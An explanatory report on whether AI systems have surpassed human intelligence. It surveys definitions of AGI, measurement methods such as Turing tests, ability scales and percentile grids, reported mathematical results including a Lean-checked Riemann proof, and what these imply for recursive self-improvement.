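# Whether machines have surpassed human intelligence, and what the evidence implies for recursive self-improvement

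## What do human-level intelligence and recursive self-improvement mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI, and each improved system is better than the last at making the next improvement. Some people who doubt it claim that there is no conclusive evidence that any machine exceeds general human cognition, and that this lack of evidence bears on whether AI could design successively more capable AI. At the end of 2026, people disagree about both claims, and much of the disagreement is about what the terms mean.

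On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis is a nineteenth-century conjecture about where a particular function equals zero. Two days later Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote that superintelligence had arrived, but he did not say which model he meant, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, disagreed. He said that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to do so with about 20 hours of practice, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

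The part about AI designing AI had its own news that month. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research inside Anthropic and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR put most of the acceleration down to AI, while human researchers remained in control of the work, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

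### Human-level, compared with which humans?

Human-level intelligence means performing as well as a stated person or group of people across the range of human cognitive abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with human-level intelligence, and superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Whether a system counts as human-level depends on whom it is compared with, which people often don't specify.

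Whether a system has surpassed human intelligence depends on which humans it is compared with. A hypothetical system might match a competent professional in every field, but do no better. It would draft contracts as well as a good lawyer, read scans as well as a good radiologist and write software as well as a good engineer. This system would far surpass the median adult, who can do none of these jobs at that level. But it would be worse than the best expert in each field, and far less capable than humanity working together, because whole research communities solve problems over decades that none of their members could solve alone.

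Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, define two of these levels in *From AGI to ASI*. They use AGI for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited tools could build a superintelligence to do the task, and then no machine could ever count as better than people. The all-round professional imagined above falls between the two definitions, though they allow that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence.

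The answer changes again when the comparison is with experts and covers a narrower range of tasks. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, compared a new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, with most human experts on most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, and concluded that it "almost" met that standard. "Jagged" describes abilities that far exceed people's on some tasks and fall well behind on others. This standard leaves out physical work and dealings with other people, so LeCun's point about driving would not count against the model.

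A system's breadth is separate from its level of ability. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely express themselves. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived when machines began to have language. Many other people now use "AGI" for something well above the human level. Given this distinction between breadth and level, Musk and LeCun were partly talking about different things. Musk had in mind the level that a system reached in one very hard field, and LeCun had in mind the breadth of what people do without effort, so both could be right.

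Another comparison treats the brain as hardware and looks at how fast it moves information, how much it stores and how much energy it uses. Computers already do better on several of these measures. Genewein and colleagues point out that language models take in several books in seconds, and that a developer can copy an AI system together with everything it has experienced, or pause it and move it to a faster machine. The brain may keep an advantage in energy use, because analog computation could in principle need less energy. They also cite N. Lawrence's argument that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time, so slow hardware may even help. But bandwidth and storage do not show whether a machine reasons, plans or invents as well as a person, and most of the debate is about this kind of cognitive performance.

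### Good's explosion and Yudkowsky's seed

The idea that machines might surpass people by designing their own successors goes back at least to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would also be better than people at designing its successors. He had no doubt that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would take machines far beyond human intelligence.

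Good compares the machine with the cleverest person in every activity. This standard is much higher than the median adult but lower than the DeepMind researchers' army of experts. His argument in this passage covers only a machine that meets the standard, so it leaves open whether a less intelligent machine could start the same process.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later described a narrower idea, which he named "seed AI". *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) traces it to his writings of 2001 and 2007 and describes its core as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. A chess program that plays a million games against itself gets better at chess but no better at designing chess programs, so it has not expanded its capacity to improve in this sense.

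Zhang and colleagues also describe a grading by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that draws the same distinction. The lowest level is plain self-modification, as when a computer virus rewrites its own code without getting better at anything. The next level is "weak" recursive self-improvement, where a system improves within a fixed method and the returns shrink, as in automated search for better neural network designs. "Strong" recursive self-improvement requires the method of improvement itself to get better.

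### What there is to improve in a current model

A large language model consists mainly of a vast set of numbers, called weights, that it uses to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set the weights through pretraining, in which they run enormous amounts of text through the model, compare each prediction with the word that actually followed, and adjust the weights slightly to make that word more probable. To predict well, a model needs grammar and, as Musser adds, considerable knowledge of the world.

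Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. In the kind Salvaggio describes, developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum or a program that must pass certain tests. When an attempt succeeds, they adjust the model to produce more text of that kind. Salvaggio credits this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, but he argues that gains on checkable tasks do not imply gains in the other abilities that self-improvement would need. His inference is sound but limited, because a large part of building AI is writing code, which is checkable.

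Developers build a harness around the finished model, which is the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, also include the stopping rules and the code that coordinates the steps. They call a model an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it only answers once. The harness can greatly affect a model's performance. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with the testers' standard harness, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026).

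So an AI system could try to improve AI by working on the training data, the training method, the checks that determine which attempts succeed, the harness, or the chips. Genewein and colleagues roughly estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on it grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Inventing better algorithms would directly affect the factor of three, but it would not in itself give the system more chips.

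### Four things that people run together

Suppose an AI company wants to train its next model faster. An engineer has the current model write faster training code, tests the result and puts it to use. This is AI helping people build AI, and it has grown quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the stages at that company. Until 2023 people wrote the code themselves. Then they copied short snippets from chatbots, then agents edited whole files, and now agents run code and hand hours of work to other agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that increasing AI participation alone does not demonstrate recursion, which is a sustained process in which each improvement feeds the next.

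Suppose an agent rewrites its own harness, adds a tool it lacked, and then fixes more bugs. It has improved part of itself. Chen and colleagues call this bounded self-refinement if the improvement is measured against a fixed standard from outside the system, such as a set of tests. The improvement then tends to level off. It may also stay local, since an agent that fixes more bugs could be no better at designing its next harness.

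Self-improvement becomes recursive when the quicker training code lets the company train a better model, which then finds the next speed-up more readily than its predecessor would have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows this loop to run through a whole research organisation, including its people, agents, automatic checks and computers, so no single program has to rewrite itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* instead describes an AI system that improves its own architecture, training or code, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as a system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that change even the criteria by which they judge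 an improvement. A company with people in its recursive loop could therefore truthfully deny that it has recursive self-improvement by Anthropic's definition.

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that accelerates until capability far exceeds the human level. Recursive self-improvement can also level off. If one round adds 10 points on some scale, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, each round builds on the one before, but the total gain never passes 20. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the condition for acceleration: a gain in research ability must produce enough extra research output to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress.

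The "singularity" in Musk's post is an even stronger notion, at least in its mathematical sense. Genewein and colleagues explain that a mathematical singularity requires hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing, so that the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. They add that frictions usually slow growth in real, finite systems long before that. In common use, the word means little more than very rapid progress.

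### What could "conclusive" mean?

Mathematicians can expect a proof to settle a question because they agree on what a proof is, but there is no such agreement about general intelligence. NDTV notes that no universally agreed threshold exists for AGI or for superintelligence, and people who claim that machines have reached one do not always define it. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society observed that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. If evidence is conclusive only when all sides accept it, a lack of conclusive evidence is almost guaranteed, and it reflects unsettled definitions more than the machines' abilities.

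The word can also mean evidence that makes one answer much more probable than the other. A result supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a test result is ten times as likely from a system with human-level intelligence as from one without it, a sceptic who began at 20% should move to about 71%, and someone who began at 50% should move to about 91%. They still disagree, but both are now much more confident that the system has human-level intelligence. This works only if they share a definition of human-level intelligence and the result bears on it. The Riemann proof, if it stands, is strong evidence about mathematical ability but weak evidence about driving, and no single success in one field can establish superiority in virtually all of them.

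A more practical obstacle is that outsiders cannot see most of the evidence about what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but it reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions and accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check. How much weight outside readers should give the assessment therefore depends partly on how much they trust METR's judgement of documents that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

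## How can a machine's intelligence be compared with a person's?

Even if everyone agreed to compare machines with the median adult, they would need a measurement that means the same thing for both, and nobody has one that all sides accept. Researchers have tried conversation, batteries of ability tests, percentile grades, speed of learning and the computing power of the brain. These methods measure different things, so they can give different answers about the same system.

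### Passing for a person

The computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed the best-known method in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and must decide which is the person. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart. This was the main test of machine intelligence for decades, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

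*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a simpler version, in which the judge talked with a single partner for five minutes. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations, real people in 67%, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows a short list of rules, in 22%. This version is probably easier for a machine than Turing's, because the judge has no person to compare it with.

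In 2025 researchers at the same university ran the three-party version that Turing described. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine for five minutes and then chose which one was the person. The experiment had 1,023 games, some with undergraduates and some with participants recruited through the online service Prolific, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds GPT‑4.5 Can Be Mistaken for a Human*. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. Judges who guessed would have chosen the machine half the time, so with GPT-4.5 they did worse than guessing.

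These results depended on instructing the model to adopt a humanlike persona. Without those instructions, judges chose GPT-4.5 only about 36% of the time. The model's knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in both conditions, and mainly its manner changed. Because that change can double the score, the test largely measures manner. Jones and Bergen reached a similar view in 2024, when they examined how judges decided and found that style and social cues seemed to matter more than intelligence as people usually understand it.

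The test also cannot show that a machine has surpassed people, because the best a machine can do is seem human. A machine that instantly answered hard questions in twenty languages would give itself away, so to pass it has to hide any ability that people lack.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people change what counts as "real" intelligence whenever a machine meets the existing standard. For example, people once treated chess as a proxy for thinking, but stopped after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hofstadter is partly right, but people also had a good reason to change their minds. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory showed that chess requires less general intelligence than many had assumed.

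### Testing one ability at a time

Psychologists usually judge a person's intelligence from many short tests rather than one conversation. They use a statistical method called factor analysis to see which scores rise and fall together. More than a century of this work led to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges human abilities in three layers: a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

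*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts this theory to machines. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its scale has ten domains worth 10 percentage points each, and only a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

| Domain | An example of what it tests | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
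| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Extending a list of digits and then reversing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Naming many uses for a pencil, and not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
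| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Telling whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Naming the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain has its own subscores. The 10 points for reasoning, for example, consist of 4 for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. One adaptation test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting task, in which a person sorts cards and has to infer the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 scored 7 for reasoning because it lost 2 of the points for induction and the 1 for adaptation.

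In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. The 57% is therefore a score for a 2025 system and does not measure GPT-6 Astra or other recent models.

The total also depends on which abilities are included. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that the ten domains leave out six other broad abilities in the human theory, mostly sensory or physical ones such as smell, touch and the control of movement. Evaluators grade the tasks themselves, so two of them can give the same system different scores. The standard is also stricter than "well-educated adult" suggests, since many people with a university degree would fall short of 100%, which requires mastery of every domain.

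*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of competing definitions of AGI, credits the approach with taking its list of abilities from a theory that predates the dispute, so nobody can quietly drop a domain after seeing a favourite system fail it. But people chose how to adapt and weight the tests, and who certifies the result, with AI already in mind. The audit also finds it unclear whether a system may rely on prompting from a person.

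A deeper disagreement about GPT-5's zero for memory storage is whether ways of working around the weakness should count. Developers often make up for a model's inability to retain new information by giving it a very long input, such as all the code in a project, every time they use it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which one strength covers for a weakness, and argue that it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends testing the whole system together with its built-in tools, so a model whose harness writes notes and searches them later might get some credit for memory. The paper acknowledges that this is awkward, because it is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

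### When the same test measures something different

A psychologist reads out eight digits and asks a person to repeat them backwards. A correct answer shows that the person can hold the digits in mind and rearrange them. A language model gets the digits as text that stays in its input while it writes the answer, so it can refer back to them at every step. Its correct answer is therefore much weaker evidence of the ability the test was designed to measure.

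A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures, and psychologists established the validity of intelligence tests on people. They could infer a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can solve hard calculus problems, for example, can almost certainly remember what they did yesterday. The same inference would have been wrong for GPT-5, which got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories.

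Abilities also correlate across AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that many capabilities improve together as developers use more computation in pretraining. It is therefore reasonable to expect a larger model to beat a smaller one on most tests, but this correlation doesn't show that a model with one human ability also has the others that usually accompany it in people.

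Memorisation also makes a model's test score harder to interpret than a person's. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, according to Scientific American. A person with that score has almost certainly learned to apply the law to new cases, because nobody can memorise enough past questions to do so well. A model may have been trained on thousands of similar questions. Evaluators can reduce this problem by rewording the questions or keeping them private, and Burnell and colleagues recommend the latter.

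A test can also underrate a machine. A person who couldn't say which letter is missing from "do_r" would seem barely literate, but GPT-4 got zero on questions like this and full marks for writing. Language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, so they don't have a reader's direct access to individual letters. A question that tests a person's literacy therefore partly tests a model's perception.

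Some of these problems have practical remedies. If a system can search the internet during a history test, Burnell and colleagues would let the human participants search as well, though the test would then compare searching rather than memory. To validate a test for machines, researchers would need to show that its scores predict what machines do outside the test. Burnell and colleagues accept that much of this work remains to be done. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using the literature on testing people. This may partly explain why the validation work is at such an early stage.

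### Ranking machines among people

Another approach grades a system by the share of people it outperforms. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known version, "Levels of AGI", in 2023. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Because the comparison is with skilled adults, a Competent translation system has to match a typical translator rather than a typical adult, who may speak only one language.

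The framework also classes each system as narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the framework, in which Deep Blue and AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, are both Virtuoso Narrow AI. The best language models of the time were Competent at a narrow set of tasks, such as short essays and simple code. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) rates models of around 2024 as only "Emerging" general systems, which is below Competent. Those grades are more than two years old, but they show how a model can be Competent at some tasks and still rank below Competent as a general system.

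The grid specifies whom machines are compared with, but it isn't a test. It grades general systems by their percentile across "most tasks", so somebody has to decide which tasks to include and find skilled people to do them. A system's grade could change if the list of tasks does. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected that the grid treats generality as all or nothing, and they proposed five degrees of generality based on how many kinds of task a system masters.

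Burnell and colleagues built on the grid and tried to supply the procedure it lacked. They divide cognition into ten faculties. The scale of Hendrycks and colleagues has no separate domains for some of these, such as social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). Evaluators would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They would then report the percentage of these adults the system outperforms in each faculty.

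So far the framework has produced profiles only of hypothetical systems, because there are no good tests for much of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, since no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. A sample of a thousand adults, for example, probably wouldn't include a leading mathematician. Percentiles also can't show how far a system exceeds the best people. A program slightly better than every chess player would get the same grade as one that was far better.

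### How efficiently does it learn?

All the methods so far measure what a system can do now. François Chollet, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce high skill at almost any task with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula is:

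intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when the final task differs a lot from anything the learner practised. Prior knowledge is what the learner already had that helps with the task, and experience is what it takes in while learning. The full version of the measure also weights the tasks and averages over different courses of training. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the same idea as a ratio, the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required.

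Suppose two learners reach a skill of 0.8 at a new game, and the difficulty of generalising is 0.5 for both. The first had 10 units of prior knowledge and needed 10 units of experience, so it scores (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.02. The second also had 10 units of prior knowledge but needed 190 units of experience, so it scores 0.002. They play equally well, but the first is ten times as intelligent by this measure. If the first learner had actually read a huge collection of game guides, and its prior knowledge was really 990 units, its score would fall to 0.0004 and it would be the less intelligent of the two.

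The example shows why the formula is hard to apply to language models. Nobody knows how to measure pretraining on an enormous amount of text in the same units as a person's childhood and the evolution of the human brain. LeCun's comparison with teenage drivers has the same problem. The 20 hours of practice are only part of what a 17-year-old brings to driving, along with 17 years of seeing and moving and whatever evolution supplied. Chollet expresses these amounts using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. No general procedure can compute that length, so practical tests have to use substitutes. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, compares how many actions systems and people need on its puzzles, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. This accounts for experience during the puzzle but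 not for what the model learned beforehand.

The commentary *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) supports defining intelligence as efficient learning, but questions whether this covers everything people mean by the word. The distinction matters a lot for recursive self-improvement, because a model that needed a large part of the internet to learn programming is an inefficient learner but can still write the code that trains its successor. Inefficient learning would hold it back more on research problems unlike anything in its training data.

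### Counting the brain's operations

Some researchers compare hardware instead of behaviour. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many basic arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to match the brain's abilities. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four estimation methods. He did the work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to forecast when AI could do what people do.

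One kind of estimate starts with the brain's mechanisms. The brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections that carry signals between nerve cells. If each passes about one signal per second, and a computer needs about ten operations to reproduce the effect of a signal, the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. All three numbers are uncertain, and the result could easily be off by a factor of a hundred. Other estimates start from brain regions whose work computers can already approximate, from the energy the brain uses, or from the amount of communication inside it. Carlsmith concluded that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain.

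Because of that proviso, matching the number is not evidence about a machine's cognition. High-end AI chips already perform about 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. A chip that multiplies random numbers at this speed does as much arithmetic as one that runs a language model, but it understands nothing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, although the same computers could run both.

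The estimate is more useful as evidence about what is possible. If it is roughly right, a lack of computing power doesn't prevent a machine from performing as well as a brain, and the remaining task is to find the right software and training. AI systems can work on both. The estimate covers only the computation needed to run a finished system, not how much more that search would take.

### Turning ten scores into one verdict

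Suppose researchers solved all these problems and could measure ten abilities fairly in both people and machines. A system scores 150% of the median adult's score on eight abilities and 20% on the other two. To decide whether it has human-level intelligence, the researchers have to combine the ten scores, and there are several reasonable ways to do that.

| Rule | Result | Reaches 100? |
|---|---|---|
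| Ordinary mean | 124 | Yes |
| Geometric mean (multiply the ten scores, take the tenth root) | 100.2 | Barely |
| Mean after capping each score at 100 | 84 | No |
| Harmonic mean (ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals) | 65 | No |
| Lowest score | 20 | No |

The ordinary mean is (8 × 150 + 2 × 20) ÷ 10, which is 124. Capping each score at 100 lowers the mean to 84, because extra strength in one ability can no longer make up for weakness in another. If every ability must reach the human level, only the lowest score counts, and the system scores 20. The system is the same in every row. It would also pass a rule that required the median level on "most" abilities, since it reaches that level on eight out of ten.

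The scale of Hendrycks and colleagues works like the capped mean, since no domain can earn more than 10 points. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that strong domains can still compensate for a complete failure elsewhere. He recalculated GPT-5's score using averages that penalise unevenness more and more. The score fell from 58% with the ordinary mean (his total differs slightly from the published 57%) to 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. His preferred measure averages the scores over the whole range from the ordinary to the harmonic mean, and gives GPT-5 24%.

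Fourati is right that an average can hide a severe weakness, and Hendrycks and colleagues give the same warning about their own total and recommend publishing the full profile with it. But his 24% is no more objective than their 57%. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Making that number a thousand times smaller would lower the geometric mean from 16% to about 8% without any change in GPT-5's abilities.

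A score of "150% of the median adult" assumes a scale with a natural zero, which most tests lack. Reading speed has one, so 300 words per minute is 150% of 200. Reasoning tests don't, so it's much less clear what it would mean to reason 150% as well as somebody, and a different set of questions could turn the 150 into 110 or 300. This would change the ordinary mean a lot but wouldn't change the capped mean or the lowest score.

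The choice of rule can have legal consequences. Scientific American reports that under the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025, an expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The panel would need some way to weigh strengths against weaknesses. Others have chosen their own rules. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applied three criteria that the consultancy's analysts had written a year earlier.

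The sensible rule depends on the purpose of the comparison. If a machine has to replace a person who works alone, its worst ability may decide whether it can do the job. If it works in a team, people can do the work that needs the two abilities at 20%, so the eight at 150% matter more. For recursive self-improvement, the abilities that matter are those AI research requires. A system with 20% in hearing and smell could still design a better model, but one with 20% in learning from its own experiments would probably struggle. Each of the five rules in the table gives these two systems the same score.

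## Where do AI systems now exceed people, and where do they fall short?

By November 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but the best systems still failed most of the projects in a test of paid freelance work. Both results come from Anthropic's models in the same month. Companies publish dozens of scores with each new model but seldom include a human score, so comparing the models with people often requires knowing who else has tried the task and how they did.

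### Mathematics

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the second version of Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, against 83.0% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tier 4 is now saturated, meaning that almost no problems are left to separate a good system from a better one. A near-perfect score shows that a system can keep up with specialists in many fields at once, which hardly any mathematician could do. It doesn't show that the system can go beyond what specialists already know, because mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers.

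To make progress on an open problem in mathematics, an AI system has to improve on the work of every mathematician who has tried it, a much higher standard than any benchmark. Some prime numbers come in close pairs, such as 11 and 13, and mathematicians want to know how close together such pairs keep occurring as the numbers get larger. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra then "helped establish" a bound of 186, though it is unclear how much people contributed. Astra also improved part of a formula for unusually large gaps between primes that nobody had improved for more than 80 years. OpenAI published proofs of both results.

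The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a far bigger result, and outsiders have checked it more thoroughly. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is exactly 1/2. If so, the number of primes below any given value never strays far from mathematicians' estimate of it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files rather than a conventional proof. He wrote the code with Claude in Lean, a programming language for expressing mathematical arguments so that a computer can check every step.

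A small part of Lean, called the kernel, starts from basic logical axioms and accepts a step only if it follows from what came before. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel applies fixed rules literally, whereas a language model produces plausible text that can be wrong. Claude could therefore make any number of mistakes on the way without weakening the finished proof.

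A bug in the kernel could still have let a false step through, so the Lean community ran the proof through several independent checkers in different programming languages. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Malicious code in the original files could also have interfered, so the checkers worked on an exported copy.

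The other danger was that the code might have proved an easier statement under the same name. Two separate tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the two matched. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also confirmed that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions, but not all the functions that mathematicians expect to behave this way.

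On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that the statement and the proof were correct. A day later, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. The listing is weak evidence against the proof, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

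Lean can't check who did the work, but Alpöge says that he and an internal version of Claude worked on the problem for about six weeks. He steered the search towards promising approaches, and Claude proposed and developed arguments, some of them beyond his own command of the mathematics. He works for Anthropic, which went public that same week, so readers have more reason to be cautious about his account than about the proof. If the account is accurate, an expert and a machine together solved a problem that had been open since 1859, and the machine supplied mathematics that the expert could not have. This is strong evidence that Claude exceeds nearly all people at finding proofs, but it doesn't show that a machine can choose a great problem and solve it alone.

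The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody fully understands the proof yet. He was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks without finding an error and has drafted an explanation of the methods for other mathematicians. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. The shorter version is easier to study but is still far from an explanation that a mathematician could teach.

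AI systems have also become very fast at translating known proofs into Lean. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic used 1,000 agents running Claude Fable 5.2 to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, compared with 11 days for an earlier research version of Claude. People had already found the proof, so this shows speed and accuracy more than invention.

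Anthropic also claims that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes and quantum gravity. This claim deserves less confidence than the Riemann proof until other physicists have worked through it, because they can't check it by running a program overnight.

### An unfamiliar game, with and without memory

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, requires a system to discover the goal for itself, whereas a mathematician usually knows what would count as a solution. It places the system in a small game-like world it has never seen, gives it no instructions, and records whether it works out the rules and reaches the goal. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that human testers solve essentially all of these worlds.

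GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another harness on the same day in September 2026. The standard harness removes the model's reasoning after every move, so if Astra has worked out that a red tile sends it back to the start, it may have to work this out again. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, keeps the reasoning. OpenAI says the adapter changes two settings to match how people use the model, and that neither change specifically targets ARC-AGI-3.

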